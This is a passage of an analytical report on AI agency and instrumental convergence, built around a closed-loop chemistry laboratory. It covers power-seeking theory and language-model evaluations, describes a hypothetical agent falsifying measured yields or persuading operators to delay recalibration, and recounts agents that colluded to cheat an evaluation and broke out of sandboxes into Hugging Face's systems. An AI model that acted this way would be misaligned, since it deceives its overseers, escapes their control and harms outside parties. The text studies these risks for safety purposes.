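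Both cases have laboratory versions. If every recipe in the table gave no product, or if every recipe gave 99%, the loop's MEG toward yield would be zero, even though the same program scored 6.4 on the real table. MacDermott and colleagues can correctly reply that MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, but then a score of zero can't rule out goals. Kenton and colleagues' test does better here, because one can restore the real yields and see whether the loop's choices change.

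Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely one should describe a goal, such as whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. This is hard to settle for animals and language models. To show how hard it is to find goals by looking inside a system, they trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from the weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. A laboratory loop is an easier case because people wrote its objective in a settings file that anyone can read. It is still unclear how far "yield" in that file refers to the product and how far it refers to a number from the chromatograph.

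Their objection is stronger when people are involved. When two mice watch each other, each one's best move depends on the other's, so the causal diagram contains a cycle. Game-theoretic methods can sometimes handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The chemistry in a flask does not react to the loop's strategy, so the calculation for the running loop avoids this problem. Operators do react, as Snapp and Brown did when they kept revising their settings. Kenton and colleagues face a related problem. Their algorithm cannot distinguish two agents that share a utility, so it merges a robot and the human it assists into one. It would also treat a chemist and a loop that both work for higher yield as a single agent, which would be wrong when deciding who is responsible for an accident.

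Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such measures describe the fit between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. They accept that the measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions openly and apply the measures in suitable settings. Kagan and colleagues object that this sort of conclusion makes agency a property of a perspective instead of a system. For a closed-loop laboratory, little depends on who is right. The loop's choices change when the yields change but not when only the waste does, and an experimenter can check this whether or not they call the loop an agent.

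### Verdicts

| Criterion | Final recipe | Running loop | Loop with its designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts if its actions have different effects (Kenton and colleagues) | No | Yes for measured yield, if the campaign counts as learning; no for waste | Yes, for cost and waste as well |
| More simply described as an agent than as a device (Orseau and colleagues) | No, but the method can wrongly favour "agent" | Borderline, like the thermostat | Almost certainly |
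| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Zero, as it has only one option | About 6.4 of 7.45 nats for one late choice; zero for goals that no recipe affects | Positive for more goals; hard to compute |
| Functional agency (Miehling and colleagues) | None | Similar to an adaptive robotic gripper | Human level |
| Changes its own processing rule (Kagan and colleagues) | No | Only if it re-estimates its kernel | Yes |
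| Sets its own ends | No | No | Yes, through the people |

A "yes" or "no" in this table does not establish whether a system is dangerous or safe. The final recipe is not an agent on any sensible reading, but if the mixture gives off a toxic gas, it will do so every time a technician follows the recipe. A higher MEG score does not mean more danger either, because MEG adds up over decisions. A campaign of 50 separate choices among 1,728 recipes could reach at most 373 nats, while a thermostat that switches on or off once a minute could reach 998 nats in a day.

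A "yes" does help people predict which measurements the loop might exploit. A loop that adapts to whatever raises the reported yield will also adapt to an impurity that the chromatograph counts as product, so the reported yield is worth checking by other means. The table is much less useful for predicting whether a system will gain money or access. A system could meet every criterion for being an agent toward yield and still have no output that gains it an extra experiment, or have such an output and never use it.

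## What could explain why it does not seek resources?

A closed-loop laboratory may never gain an extra experiment because it has no use for one, because it has no way to get one, or because its algorithm could not work out that getting one would help. These explanations agree about every ordinary campaign, so nobody can separate them by watching more campaigns. They disagree about what would happen if some other feature of the laboratory changed:

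- If the narrow objective is sufficient, a loop that raises the yield of one product would not pursue money, access or running time even with open-ended actions and a far more capable algorithm.
- If the restricted actions are sufficient, a loop that can output only allowed parameter vectors would not gain these things even with a different objective and a far more capable algorithm.
- If the small model is sufficient, a loop that represents only how settings relate to yield would not gain them even with a different objective and open-ended actions.

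A fourth possible explanation is that the loop scores each experiment only by its immediate gain, not by what the experiment might make possible later.

### Narrow objectives and bounded tasks

The most developed argument that the system's objective explains why it does not seek resources is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many services rather than one general agent. LessWrong's *AI Services* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

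The philosopher Nick Bostrom claims that a wide range of final goals would lead an agent to the same instrumental goals. Drexler points out that a wide range does not include all goals, and that Bostrom's discussion assumes the agent's goals concern the future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. Extra computers next week would not improve that translation, so acquiring them would waste effort, and developers who optimize for efficiency can train the system to avoid such waste. The argument does not depend on how intelligent the system is.

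A narrow goal is not enough to keep a system from seeking resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking around 1990 that playing the best possible game of chess is a narrow goal, yet a program could pursue it by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Drexler therefore requires that a task be bounded in scope and duration.

The yield of one product is a narrow objective, but whether it is bounded depends on how people state the task. "Find the best recipe" resembles Minsky's chess, because another experiment could always help until the loop has tested all 1,728 recipes. "Return the best recipe after 50 experiments" is bounded only while the 50 stays fixed, which it does because the loop has no output that changes it. If a capable planner had such an output, the budget would be another thing for it to decide. So some of the protection that seems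 to come from the objective comes from the restricted actions. A target such as the 80% conversion in the iodination campaign is a more reliable bound, since further experiments have no value once all four molecules have passed it.

Drexler also distinguishes seeking resources from receiving them. A loop that finds good catalysts may well bring its laboratory more money, because managers fund what works. He calls such tendencies tropisms and attributes them to local incentives across a whole economy rather than to any agent's plan. On his account, a growing budget is therefore not evidence that the loop sought more resources.

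He does not say how many tasks resemble translation. He supports his argument with one good example and reports no experiment in which a system with a bounded task could have acquired resources but did not.

### Limited domains

The argument from restricted actions comes up in the discussion under a 2022 forum post, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. The post mainly claims that danger comes from optimizing very hard over a broad range of possibilities, and that agents are merely the most convenient way for such optimization to affect the world. One reader objected that most highly optimized outputs are harmless. For example, measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom might take dangerous capabilities, but it only produces a number on paper.

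A reply accepts the example but argues that the measurement is safe because its domain is so limited that little remarkable can happen. It also mentions Newton–Raphson, a textbook method that improves a guess at an equation's solution step by step. The method optimizes very well and is harmless. According to the reply, a book or a manufactured part optimized without limit over everything physically possible would be a catastrophe.

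This fits the arylation loop well, since even a perfect optimizer could only pick the best of 1,728 recipes. But the thread contains arguments and no tests, and another commenter complained that the post reads more like a story than an argument.

In *Domain-limited optimization*, the research group Dovetail hypothesizes, along similar lines, that people could safely build very powerful optimizers if each one optimized along only a few dimensions of the world. The group compares this to the energy in a power line, which could do great damage elsewhere, but engineers understand wires well enough to know that it will stay inside them. The analogy is good, but the proposal is still a hope because it lacks a definition it needs, which the group expects systems theory to supply. The group also warns that some systems may be limited only temporarily.

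A list of permitted outputs is weaker than a domain in Dovetail's sense, because a permitted recipe still gives off heat and waste, but it limits what the loop can steer. A companion page, *Agents are dangerous*, contrasts this with agents that use general-purpose search, whose domain is limited only by their model of the world. The size of the model therefore matters a great deal when the outputs are open-ended, but much less when there are only 1,728, because a loop with a model of the whole company could still only send a recipe.

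### Affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence

The three explanations correspond roughly to the three parts of agency described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which builds on work by Krueger and Tegmark. Affordances are the actions open to a system and the changes it can make with them. Goal-directedness is the drive to pursue goals, which requires preferring one outcome to another. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it. Each comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, in which people lose control of a powerful agent, and that eliminating any one would mitigate most kinds of that risk.

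Bengio and colleagues support this mainly by reasoning about what agency is. Their example of missing affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Partial limits are harder to judge. An AI system in a sealed computer environment can still influence the people who operate it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that confining a system to the internet is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because human hackers can do a great deal online and the head of an organization could work entirely online. By this standard, a recipe list is a very tight limit, because the loop can convey almost nothing to its operator.

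The loop is goal-directed in the sense Bengio and colleagues use. They say that a classifier trained only to fit its data has no goal, while one that gives double weight to one class has a preference. The loop's surrogate model resembles the plain classifier, and its acquisition function adds a preference for high yields. Bengio and colleagues also would not rely on the goal being harmless, since they expect even innocuous goals to lead capable agents toward self-preservation and power. They disagree with Drexler less than this suggests, because his claim concerns tasks with a bounded duration and they list a short planning horizon among the ways to reduce risk.

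They would limit intelligence by training a system on narrow data for one task or distilling it from a general model. They think this cannot remove the risk entirely, partly because narrow systems might collude, but may make it small enough to accept. They add that developers can also confine a narrow agent's actions to its specialty, such as operating a robotic apparatus for drug discovery. That system would be very nearly a closed-loop laboratory, with a goal, a narrow model and few available actions.

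Drexler does not think safety requires a narrow model. A translation system improves as it learns more about history, chemistry and human motives, but it still only translates text. He accepts that tight limits on a system's knowledge could make it safer, but regards giving it a focused task as a separate way to do so. If he is right, the loop's small model may help keep it safe without being necessary for safety.

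### Selection and control

A narrow objective removes the incentive to gain resources only if more resources would not help the loop. The AI researcher Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) shows where they would help by dividing what people call optimization into two kinds of process. A selection process can try any option, gets a score for each, and is judged only on its final choice. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts and affects what it can do next.

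In choosing recipes, the arylation loop performs selection. It can test them in any order, a failed reaction doesn't make the other recipes worse, and only the best one matters at the end. Demski counts the bandit problem as control, even though its options never change, because the payoff from each choice can't be undone. The same optimization software would therefore be closer to control in a factory that sold every batch.

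Demski also notes that a clever search contains a control problem. Each evaluation uses resources and can't be undone, so the search has to choose the next one well to hit a target quickly along a single path. When evaluations use enough resources, it may be worth planning which points to test to learn the most about the options, which is close to what Bayesian optimization does.

The loop has a limited number of experiments left, and more of them would serve its objective. A planner that looked ahead to the end of the campaign would value a larger budget, even if its objective were still the yield of one product. The usual loop does not, because it looks only at the next result. This weakens the narrow-objective explanation as people usually state it. Demski describes selection and control as a rough clustering and admits to still being somewhat confused about it, but the point about scarce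 experiments does not depend on a sharp boundary between the two.

### No incentive, or no means

A system lacks the incentive to acquire a resource if having it would not affect how the system rates its options. It lacks the means if none of its outputs would get it the resource. A translation system connected to a bank account would lack the incentive, and the person with locked-in syndrome lacks the means.

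Developers could measure the difference by adding two options to the running example. Option 1,729 runs no reaction, returns a yield of 0% and gives the campaign 50 extra experiments. Option 1,730 is a dummy that returns 0% and does nothing else. The software describes both in the same way. The usual loop treats them alike. It might pick either one in its five random opening experiments, with a chance of about 0.3% for each, or try one later as it would any untested recipe. Once the 0% comes back, it has no reason to pick that option again. A planner that had an incentive to gain experiments and knew what the options did would pick option 1,729 much more often than the dummy.

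The usual loop can thus gain 50 experiments by accident. Lacking an incentive to gain a resource protects only against pursuing it persistently. Lacking the means to gain it also protects against gaining it by accident, and doesn't require anyone to understand the algorithm.

Its weakness is that people may have overlooked one of the system's outputs. A language-model agent that exchanges chat messages with its operator, like the one that ran the July 2026 campaign, can ask for a bigger budget whatever the list of recipes contains.

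### Four laboratories

Finding out which explanation is right requires changing one factor while holding the others fixed. The table below does this for the objective and the actions. A "narrow" objective here is one such as yield, which nobody minds the loop increasing, and a "harmful" objective is one that is itself damaging to achieve.

| | Restricted actions | Open-ended actions |
|---|---|---|
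| Narrow objective | Raise the yield by choosing among the 1,728 recipes | Raise the same yield with a command line, a purchasing account and email |
| Harmful objective | Raise the amount of toxic gas by choosing among the same 1,728 recipes | Raise the amount of toxic gas with a command line, a purchasing account and email |

Moving along a row changes only the actions, and moving down a column changes only the objective. This gives two predictions, and both could be correct. If a narrow objective is sufficient, the top-right system will not seek resources. If restricted actions are sufficient, the bottom-left system will not gain any, though it could still fill the room with toxic gas by running the most dangerous recipe on the list.

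The story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* belongs at the top right. A developer has built a language model and lists reasons it must be harmless: it has no wants, it does not plan, its knowledge has gaps, and so on. The developer asks for a good way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for something better, it writes a short program that would query the model for ideas and then run code to carry out each one. Nothing on the developer's list concerned what might happen to the output. The output is only text as long as people just read it, but running it turns it into an open-ended action. The developer decides not to run it, and the author then imagines a disaster that follows from running it. Because the story is fiction, it shows only that the developer's list left something out.

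The comparison works only if all four cells use the same algorithm and that algorithm is capable. A system too weak to plan a purchase would leave the company's money alone in every cell, even the bottom-right one, so every protection would look effective.

A Gaussian process cannot perform open-ended actions such as writing an email, so laboratories that allow them will usually bring in a language model. The new system then differs from the old loop in both its model and its available actions, and a direct comparison cannot separate their effects. To isolate the effect of the actions, a laboratory can first test the language model while allowing it to output only a recipe number from 1 to 1,728. Any difference between this system and the same model with a command line comes from the actions.

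The table has no row for a harmless but broad objective, such as running the company at a profit. A fuller comparison would include one, because Drexler thinks autonomous corporations could create enormous risks by applying broad understanding to unconstrained profit maximization.

### Several sufficient protections

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes are present and each would have been enough alone. A door with two bolts stays shut if someone opens only one, so a person who tests each bolt by opening it while the other is closed will find that neither seems to matter.

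Bengio and colleagues argue that if losing control of a system requires affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together, then the absence of any one is sufficient for safety. Similarly, a system pursues and gains resources only if it has the incentive to do so (a narrower condition than goal-directedness), the means and the competence. The ordinary loop has none of these. Replacing the Gaussian process with a highly capable planner supplies the competence and perhaps the incentive, but the planner can still output only recipes. Adding a purchasing account to the ordinary loop supplies the means, but the loop's expected-improvement objective gives it no reason to use the account.

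Removing one protection at a time from a safe laboratory therefore reveals little. If nothing goes wrong, the remaining protections were sufficient, but the one removed may also have been sufficient on its own. To find out whether a protection works alone, researchers would have to start from the system at the bottom right of the table and add only that protection. They should not do this with real toxic gas, but they could do it in a simulated laboratory with a simulated purchasing account.

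The source of the loop's safety therefore depends on the proposed change. If a company wants to replace the optimizer with a language model and keep the recipe list, safety depends on the list. If it wants to connect the existing optimizer to a purchasing system, safety depends on the formula that chooses experiments and the small model behind it.

Bengio and colleagues think removing one of the three properties would be enough to eliminate agency, but they design their proposed question-answering model, Scientist AI, to have both no goals and few affordances. They do so because agency comes in degrees, so any single limit may be only partial. How much a second limit helps depends on whether the two fail separately. If each failed independently in one campaign in a thousand, both would fail together in one in a million. But a laboratory can weaken several limits at once by replacing its optimizer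 with a language-model agent that has a command line, which widens the actions, enlarges the model and lengthens the planning horizon.

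## Would a narrow objective be safe with open-ended actions?

Suppose a company keeps yield as the objective but gives a capable planner a command line, a purchasing account and email instead of the list of 1,728 recipes. If a narrow objective is enough to make the system safe, the planner should not seek more resources than its operators have assigned. The best-known counterargument is a thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips.

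### The paperclip argument

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made an early version of the argument, using the example of a robot whose job is to play chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he argues, the robot will resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It will do so even though none of these things is part of its goal, because it can't play chess when switched off and plays better with more computing power.

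Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects them in almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system unless somebody explicitly counteracts them:

- improving itself
- choosing as a rational economic agent would
- protecting its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, from modification
- protecting the system that measures its utility from corruption
- protecting itself from harm
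- acquiring resources and using them efficiently

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his Self-Aware Systems website, adds details to the chess example. The robot could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, and having copies of itself in different places would make losing one matter less.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the argument its more general form. He dislikes the word "drive", since nobody has a drive to file a tax return even though filing one helps with many goals, but the underlying idea is the same. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips in its future light cone, which is every place its actions could ever affect. The argument runs roughly as follows:

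1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very capable planner could have almost any goal, including paperclips, the decimals of pi or the number of sand grains on a particular island.
2. An intelligent agent tends to take the steps that make its goal more likely, and a more intelligent one is better at recognizing them.
3. Some steps help with almost any goal. They are staying in operation, keeping the same goal, reasoning better, having better technology and having more resources.
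4. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and acquiring more of them becomes cheap.
5. Human beings consist of usable matter and may also interfere.

Bostrom concludes that such an agent would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal. He does not claim that anyone could predict which actions it would choose.

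The goal of making paperclips is as narrow as a laboratory's, since it is one countable quantity. It is also fixed, and the agent has a reason to keep it fixed, because a future version with another goal would make fewer paperclips. The goal is broad only in how far it extends in space and time. According to Bostrom, narrowing the region doesn't help much, because an agent that cared only about its home planet would still have a use for resources from elsewhere, for example to build better defences or to compute better ways of using the planet.

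Whether resources are easy to acquire depends on what the agent can do. Bostrom accepts that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may often find it not worth the effort, and that competition from equally powerful agents complicates his argument. The ordinary arylation loop has no easy way to acquire resources. A command line and a purchasing account would provide some, though nothing like those in Bostrom's example.

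### Exactly ten paperclips

An agent with a capped goal can still have a reason to keep acting. Suppose its utility is 1 if exactly ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It makes ten, counts them, and is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, so its expected utility is 0.999. If a recount has no downside and would raise its confidence to 99.99%, recounting adds 0.0009 to expected utility, so the agent recounts instead of doing nothing. Another check that raised its confidence to 99.999% would add 0.00009. All future checks together can add at most 0.001, but the next one always adds something as long as the agent is not certain.

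Bostrom makes this point with an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could keep acquiring resources to retest whether they met the specifications, provided that this had no relevant downside for it and no other action was more useful to it. The cap limits the number of paperclips it makes, but not the resources it acquires.

The incentive is tiny, however, so even a weak consideration on the other side would outweigh it. Designers have several ways to supply one.

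A cost term subtracts from the agent's utility for each action it takes. If it subtracts 0.0005 per action, the agent makes the first recount, which is worth 0.0009, and skips the next, which is worth 0.00009. Deciding what to count as a cost is difficult. If the term covers only money from the company's account, the agent loses no utility by using computing time on somebody else's machine. The designers would have to list every effect they object to, and an agent that can alter its own accounts might lower the recorded cost instead of the real one.

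Satisficing means accepting any plan that is good enough, for example one with at least a 99% chance of producing ten paperclips. "Make ten, count them and stop" passes this test, but so do "take control of the factory, make ten and guard them" and "build a second agent that maximizes the chance of making ten". Which plan the system picks depends on the order in which it considers them, not on the threshold.

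A time limit could make the agent count only paperclips that exist by Friday at five o'clock. This is Drexler's bounded duration, and it removes much of the incentive to acquire resources, because nothing the agent owned on Saturday would help it. The agent would still benefit from resources it could use before the deadline, though a shorter deadline leaves fewer of them. The limit also depends on a clock that the agent must be unable to set.

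Discounting the future constrains an agent much less than a deadline does. Suppose an agent discounts everything by 10% per day and can buy a machine that costs 1 unit and immediately produces 2 units of benefit. If it plans to buy the machine in thirty days, the benefit is worth about 0.085 today and the cost about 0.042, so the purchase is still worthwhile. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to show that discounting would not stop an agent's expansion.

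The repairs work much better together. An agent that only needs a 99% chance of making ten paperclips by Friday, and is penalized for everything it uses, would have few reasons to do anything alarming. But its safety would depend on its designers setting the right penalties and threshold and giving it a clock it couldn't change, which takes much more than choosing a narrow goal.

### "Maximize measured yield"

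The same reasoning applies to the company's new system. Its planner can run code on the computer that controls the chromatograph, place orders and write to people. The table lists five actions the planner could take, with invented numbers.

| What the agent does | Yield in the flask | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the best recipe on the old list | 98% | 98% |
| Orders a ligand that the chemists had left off the list and tests it | 99% | 99% |
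| Buys the finished product and puts it in the sample vial | No reaction | 100% |
| Changes the factor that converts the instrument's signal into a yield | 98% | 300% |
| Writes a number into the results file | No reaction | Any number |

The objective depends only on the last column, so it favours the actions near the bottom. A yield of 300% is chemically impossible, but it can still be written to a file. If the software rejects anything above 100%, the planner has a capped goal, like the agent with ten paperclips, but it can still raise the probability that the file contains 100 when the campaign ends.

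Other actions could raise the reading indirectly. More reactor time would let the agent test more recipes. Administrator access would let it keep the altered conversion factor in place, and an email could persuade an operator to postpone a recalibration or extend the campaign. The objective rewards none of these, but a planner would seek them as means to a higher reading, just as the paperclip maximizer seeks matter and energy.

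An objective ranks outcomes but doesn't limit how a system reaches them, so a system told only to maximize measured yield could still, for example, use a purchasing account. Chemists could add a penalty for using the account, but then the objective would no longer be yield alone. They could also remove the system's access to the account, which would restrict its actions.

A better measurement would solve part of the problem. If an independent laboratory confirmed the yield from a fresh run of the recipe, the last three rows would lose their advantage, provided that the agent could not influence that laboratory. Omohundro's drive to protect the measuring system would then be useful, because an agent that aimed at real product would need accurate chromatograph readings to guide its search. But the agent would still benefit from more reactor time and from an operator who extended the campaign.

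A satisficing target also works differently when the actions are open-ended. Suppose a campaign has the iodination loop's target of 80% conversion, but its chemistry allows at most 75%. An ordinary loop would use up its budget and fail. An agent that can edit the results could meet the target, but only by dishonest means.

A language model might do none of this. It has learned from human text what chemists mean by a good yield, and it may well treat editing a file as cheating. In that case its training protects the laboratory. A model that lacked this understanding, or had it and ignored it, could edit the file and still satisfy the instruction "maximize measured yield."

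### What the critics dispute

One objection is that a narrow goal can never apply beyond its original setting. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, argues that an algorithm's goal has meaning only within the search space for which people defined it. However much computing power a chess program has, it will not look for ways to win outside chess. This seems right about the ordinary loop, where expected improvement assigns a score to each of the 1,728 recipes and none to an email. But on this argument the protection comes from the search space, and the post itself goes on to raise the case of algorithms whose search space people have extended. An objective defined as "the number in the results file" would still apply outside the set of recipes, because that number has a value in every state of the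 laboratory, including those in which someone has edited the file.

Philosophers have mostly criticized the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to pursue the same means. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Under his assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, so he finds no general bias toward acquiring resources or surviving. He does find biases toward keeping one's desires, leaving less to chance, and making choices that allow more choices later.

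The bias against chance appears once there are three or more options. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome, while two others each spread their probability evenly over four outcomes of their own. If Sia's desires are drawn from a bell curve, Sia picks the certain option about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. No outcome is more attractive than another before the draw, but the certain option's expected utility varies more, so it is more often the highest of the three.

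Critics of this approach reply that most random desires would make it valuable to take control early, whatever Sia then did with it. In an online answer, Gallow says he is not at all confident about how randomly drawn desires would turn out in that situation. But he stands by a theorem that an agent with random desires, who picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, is as likely to prefer any one plan as any other. The chance that the agent starts by taking control then depends on how many plans begin that way. If refusing control leaves one possible plan and accepting it leaves nine, each with its own certain outcome, such an agent begins by accepting control nine times in ten. This is compatible with the theorem and is an instance of the bias Gallow describes toward choices that leave more choices open.

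This dispute matters less for the laboratory. Gallow asks what to expect from an agent whose desires nobody knows, but the yield agent's operators know its objective because they wrote it. They can check directly whether more reactor time would help the agent achieve that objective. It would, even if more reactor time were useful for no other goal.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises. An agent has a reason to do anything that promotes one of its goals, and acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal. So almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise but objects to the second, which depends on what it means to promote a goal. He examines accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and argues that both kinds undermine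 the conclusion.

Sharadin may be right about extreme resources and almost all goals. The argument about the yield agent requires only the much smaller claim that 50 extra experiments promote finding a better recipe, and it would be strange if a good account of promotion denied that. Sharadin also notes that one harmless goal does not refute Bostrom, who only claims that his argument holds for a wide range of goals. By the same logic, one troublesome goal such as measured yield does not establish Bostrom's general claim. An agent can also have a reason to do something that is not a sufficient reason, because the drawbacks and the risk of detection can outweigh it.

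Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute only one item on the list, the tendency to preserve one's goals. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby neglect the means to any goal it still has. If they are right, the yield agent may have no reason to stop a chemist from changing "yield" to "cost" in its settings. It would still have reason to seek reactor time while its goal was yield.

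### Tarsney on near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Suppose one option keeps everything that another offers and adds something. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is then more likely to choose the larger one. If the larger option widens the range in every direction, as an all-purpose resource such as money roughly does, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. (The older formal theorems about power-seeking rely on more specific assumptions about rewards and environments.)

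In most real choices, each option offers something the other lacks, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can predict what an agent will choose in such cases. Consider a process with four possible endings. Option A lets the agent rule out one ending and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it give one ending a probability of 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that would be happy with any of three particular endings gets what it wants with certainty under A and with probability 5/6 under B. An agent that wants only one ending gets it with probability 1/3 under A and 1/2 under B. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore can't tell which option it will take.

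The exception is absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents who maximize expected utility would be tempted to pursue it, unless they already expect a very good result without it or pursuing it has large downsides. He thinks convergence would be fairly uninformative about agents in a crowded world like the present one, where nobody can get close to absolute power and trying is risky.

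Whether such opportunities exist depends largely on the available actions. A loop that can only choose recipes has the same 1,728 to choose from after each experiment, so no choice leaves it with more power than another. A purchasing account with a €500 limit creates small differences in power between choices, and administrator access to the company's network creates larger ones. On Tarsney's analysis, then, a wider range of actions makes an agent's options more likely to differ in power, and brings the agent closer to the conditions in which instrumental convergence predicts behaviour well. This supports the view that restricted actions make closed-loop laboratories safe, whichever narrow goal people choose.

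His two exceptions also apply within a laboratory. Suppose the planner expects a reading of 70% from honest chemistry and 100% from taking control of the instrument, but the operators end the campaign with a reading of zero if they catch it. To maximize the expected reading, it takes control whenever the chance of detection is below 30%. If honest chemistry already gives 98%, it takes control only when that chance is below 2%. Good recipes and frequent checks both make tampering less attractive without changing the objective. However, an agent that cared only about beating the previous record might put little value on the honest 98%.

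Power, as Tarsney defines it, does not always come at other people's expense. For example, if friends ordering a pizza would each accept any suggestion, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Similarly, a yield-maximizing agent that bought reactor time nobody else needed would gain resources without taking control from anyone. Its power would conflict with other people's control if the reactor time belonged to another team or the operators wanted to end the campaign.

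### Tests on language models

Arguments about ideal planners don't show what existing systems do. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduces InstrumentalEval, a test of whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It has 76 written scenarios in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, self-copying, hacking and deception. In one, an AI manages three people for five days with the goal of maximizing productivity. One of them falls ill on the first day, and the AI has to report to a boss who may replace it if he thinks the project will fail. The goals are usually harmless, such as productivity or a successful conference. Another language model judges whether each answer shows instrumental behaviour.

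Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran the same scenarios on 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. Its developers had first trained it to imitate example answers, then to match preferences between pairs of answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as correct mathematics or working code. That last stage has a narrow objective, much like a yield optimizer's. The share of instrumental answers was 25.0% after imitation, 38.2% after the preference stage, 46.1% at step 200 of the last stage and 11.8% in the final version. Between imitation and the final version, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and three changed the other way. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two points.

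The fall is probably real, though the paper gives two p-values for the main test, 0.015 and 0.009. The peak is less certain. A second judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, but on only 55% at step 200, barely better than a coin toss. Agreement was 88% in the final version, no doubt partly because it is easier to agree when few answers look suspicious.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward based on checking mathematical answers gives a model little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. If so, this would favour the narrow-objective explanation. But the rate rose as well as fell during this training, and they did not compare this reward with a broader one. They warn against treating their result as evidence that models trained in this way are broadly safe.

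In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) kept the scenarios the same and varied a short text at the end of each prompt. One version told the model to prioritize completing the objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The other told it to be transparent and obey overrides, and forbade deception, copying and the use of credentials. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters gave instrumental answers 81.7% of the time with the first text and 2.8% with the second. Without instruction tuning, the rates were 60.0% and 25.4%.

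The goal in each scenario was the same in both conditions, so it cannot account for the difference. The experiment largely measures obedience, since one of the texts is practically a request for the behaviour that the test counts. This is useful for a laboratory, because a few sentences of prohibition suppress most of the behaviour in a tuned model. It is also slightly worrying, because a few sentences from someone else could bring the behaviour back, including, in principle, text in an email that the agent reads.

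A more basic limitation of both studies is that the models only wrote about what they would do. No scenario gave them a real account or machine.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models with wide scope to act broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the report by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who had spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises.

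The agents had a narrow goal, which Greenblatt (2026) summarizes in *Brief independent investigation* as getting the program that scored their evaluation to accept cheating. But they could do more than the evaluation required. They ran in separate sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate a program, yet they could message one another and get into an outside company's systems. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted several days.

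This is the closest real case to a narrow objective with open-ended actions, and it is strong evidence that a narrow objective is not enough for safety. The objective "get a good score" does not refer to Hugging Face, just as "raise the yield" does not refer to the computer that runs the chromatograph. In both cases the agent's score comes from a program that other software might influence.

The comparison has limits. The evaluation tested hacking, so breaking into a computer was much closer to the agents' assigned work than it would be for an agent that makes arylation products. About 500 agents on the message board did not join the attack, so the goal and the access did not by themselves determine what each agent did. The investigation also had no comparison group, such as the same agents pursuing the same score in sandboxes that actually isolated them. The open-ended actions were also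 unintended. The sandboxes were supposed to restrict the agents, whose actual access became clear only after they had used it.

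## What can still go wrong when the actions are restricted?

A recipe list is a tighter restriction than the sandboxes from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, because the robot has no procedure for anything off the list. To see whether such a restriction is sufficient by itself, we can keep the robot and the 1,728 recipes the same but change the objective, so that the loop looks for the recipe that does the most damage.

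### One check for every objective

Let X be the set of allowed recipes, and let h(x) be the worst harm that recipe x could do on this equipment, in whatever unit the laboratory cares about. Given an objective J, the loop runs some recipe x(J), and x(J) belongs to X whatever J is. Therefore:

h(x(J)) ≤ the largest value of h(x) for any x in X

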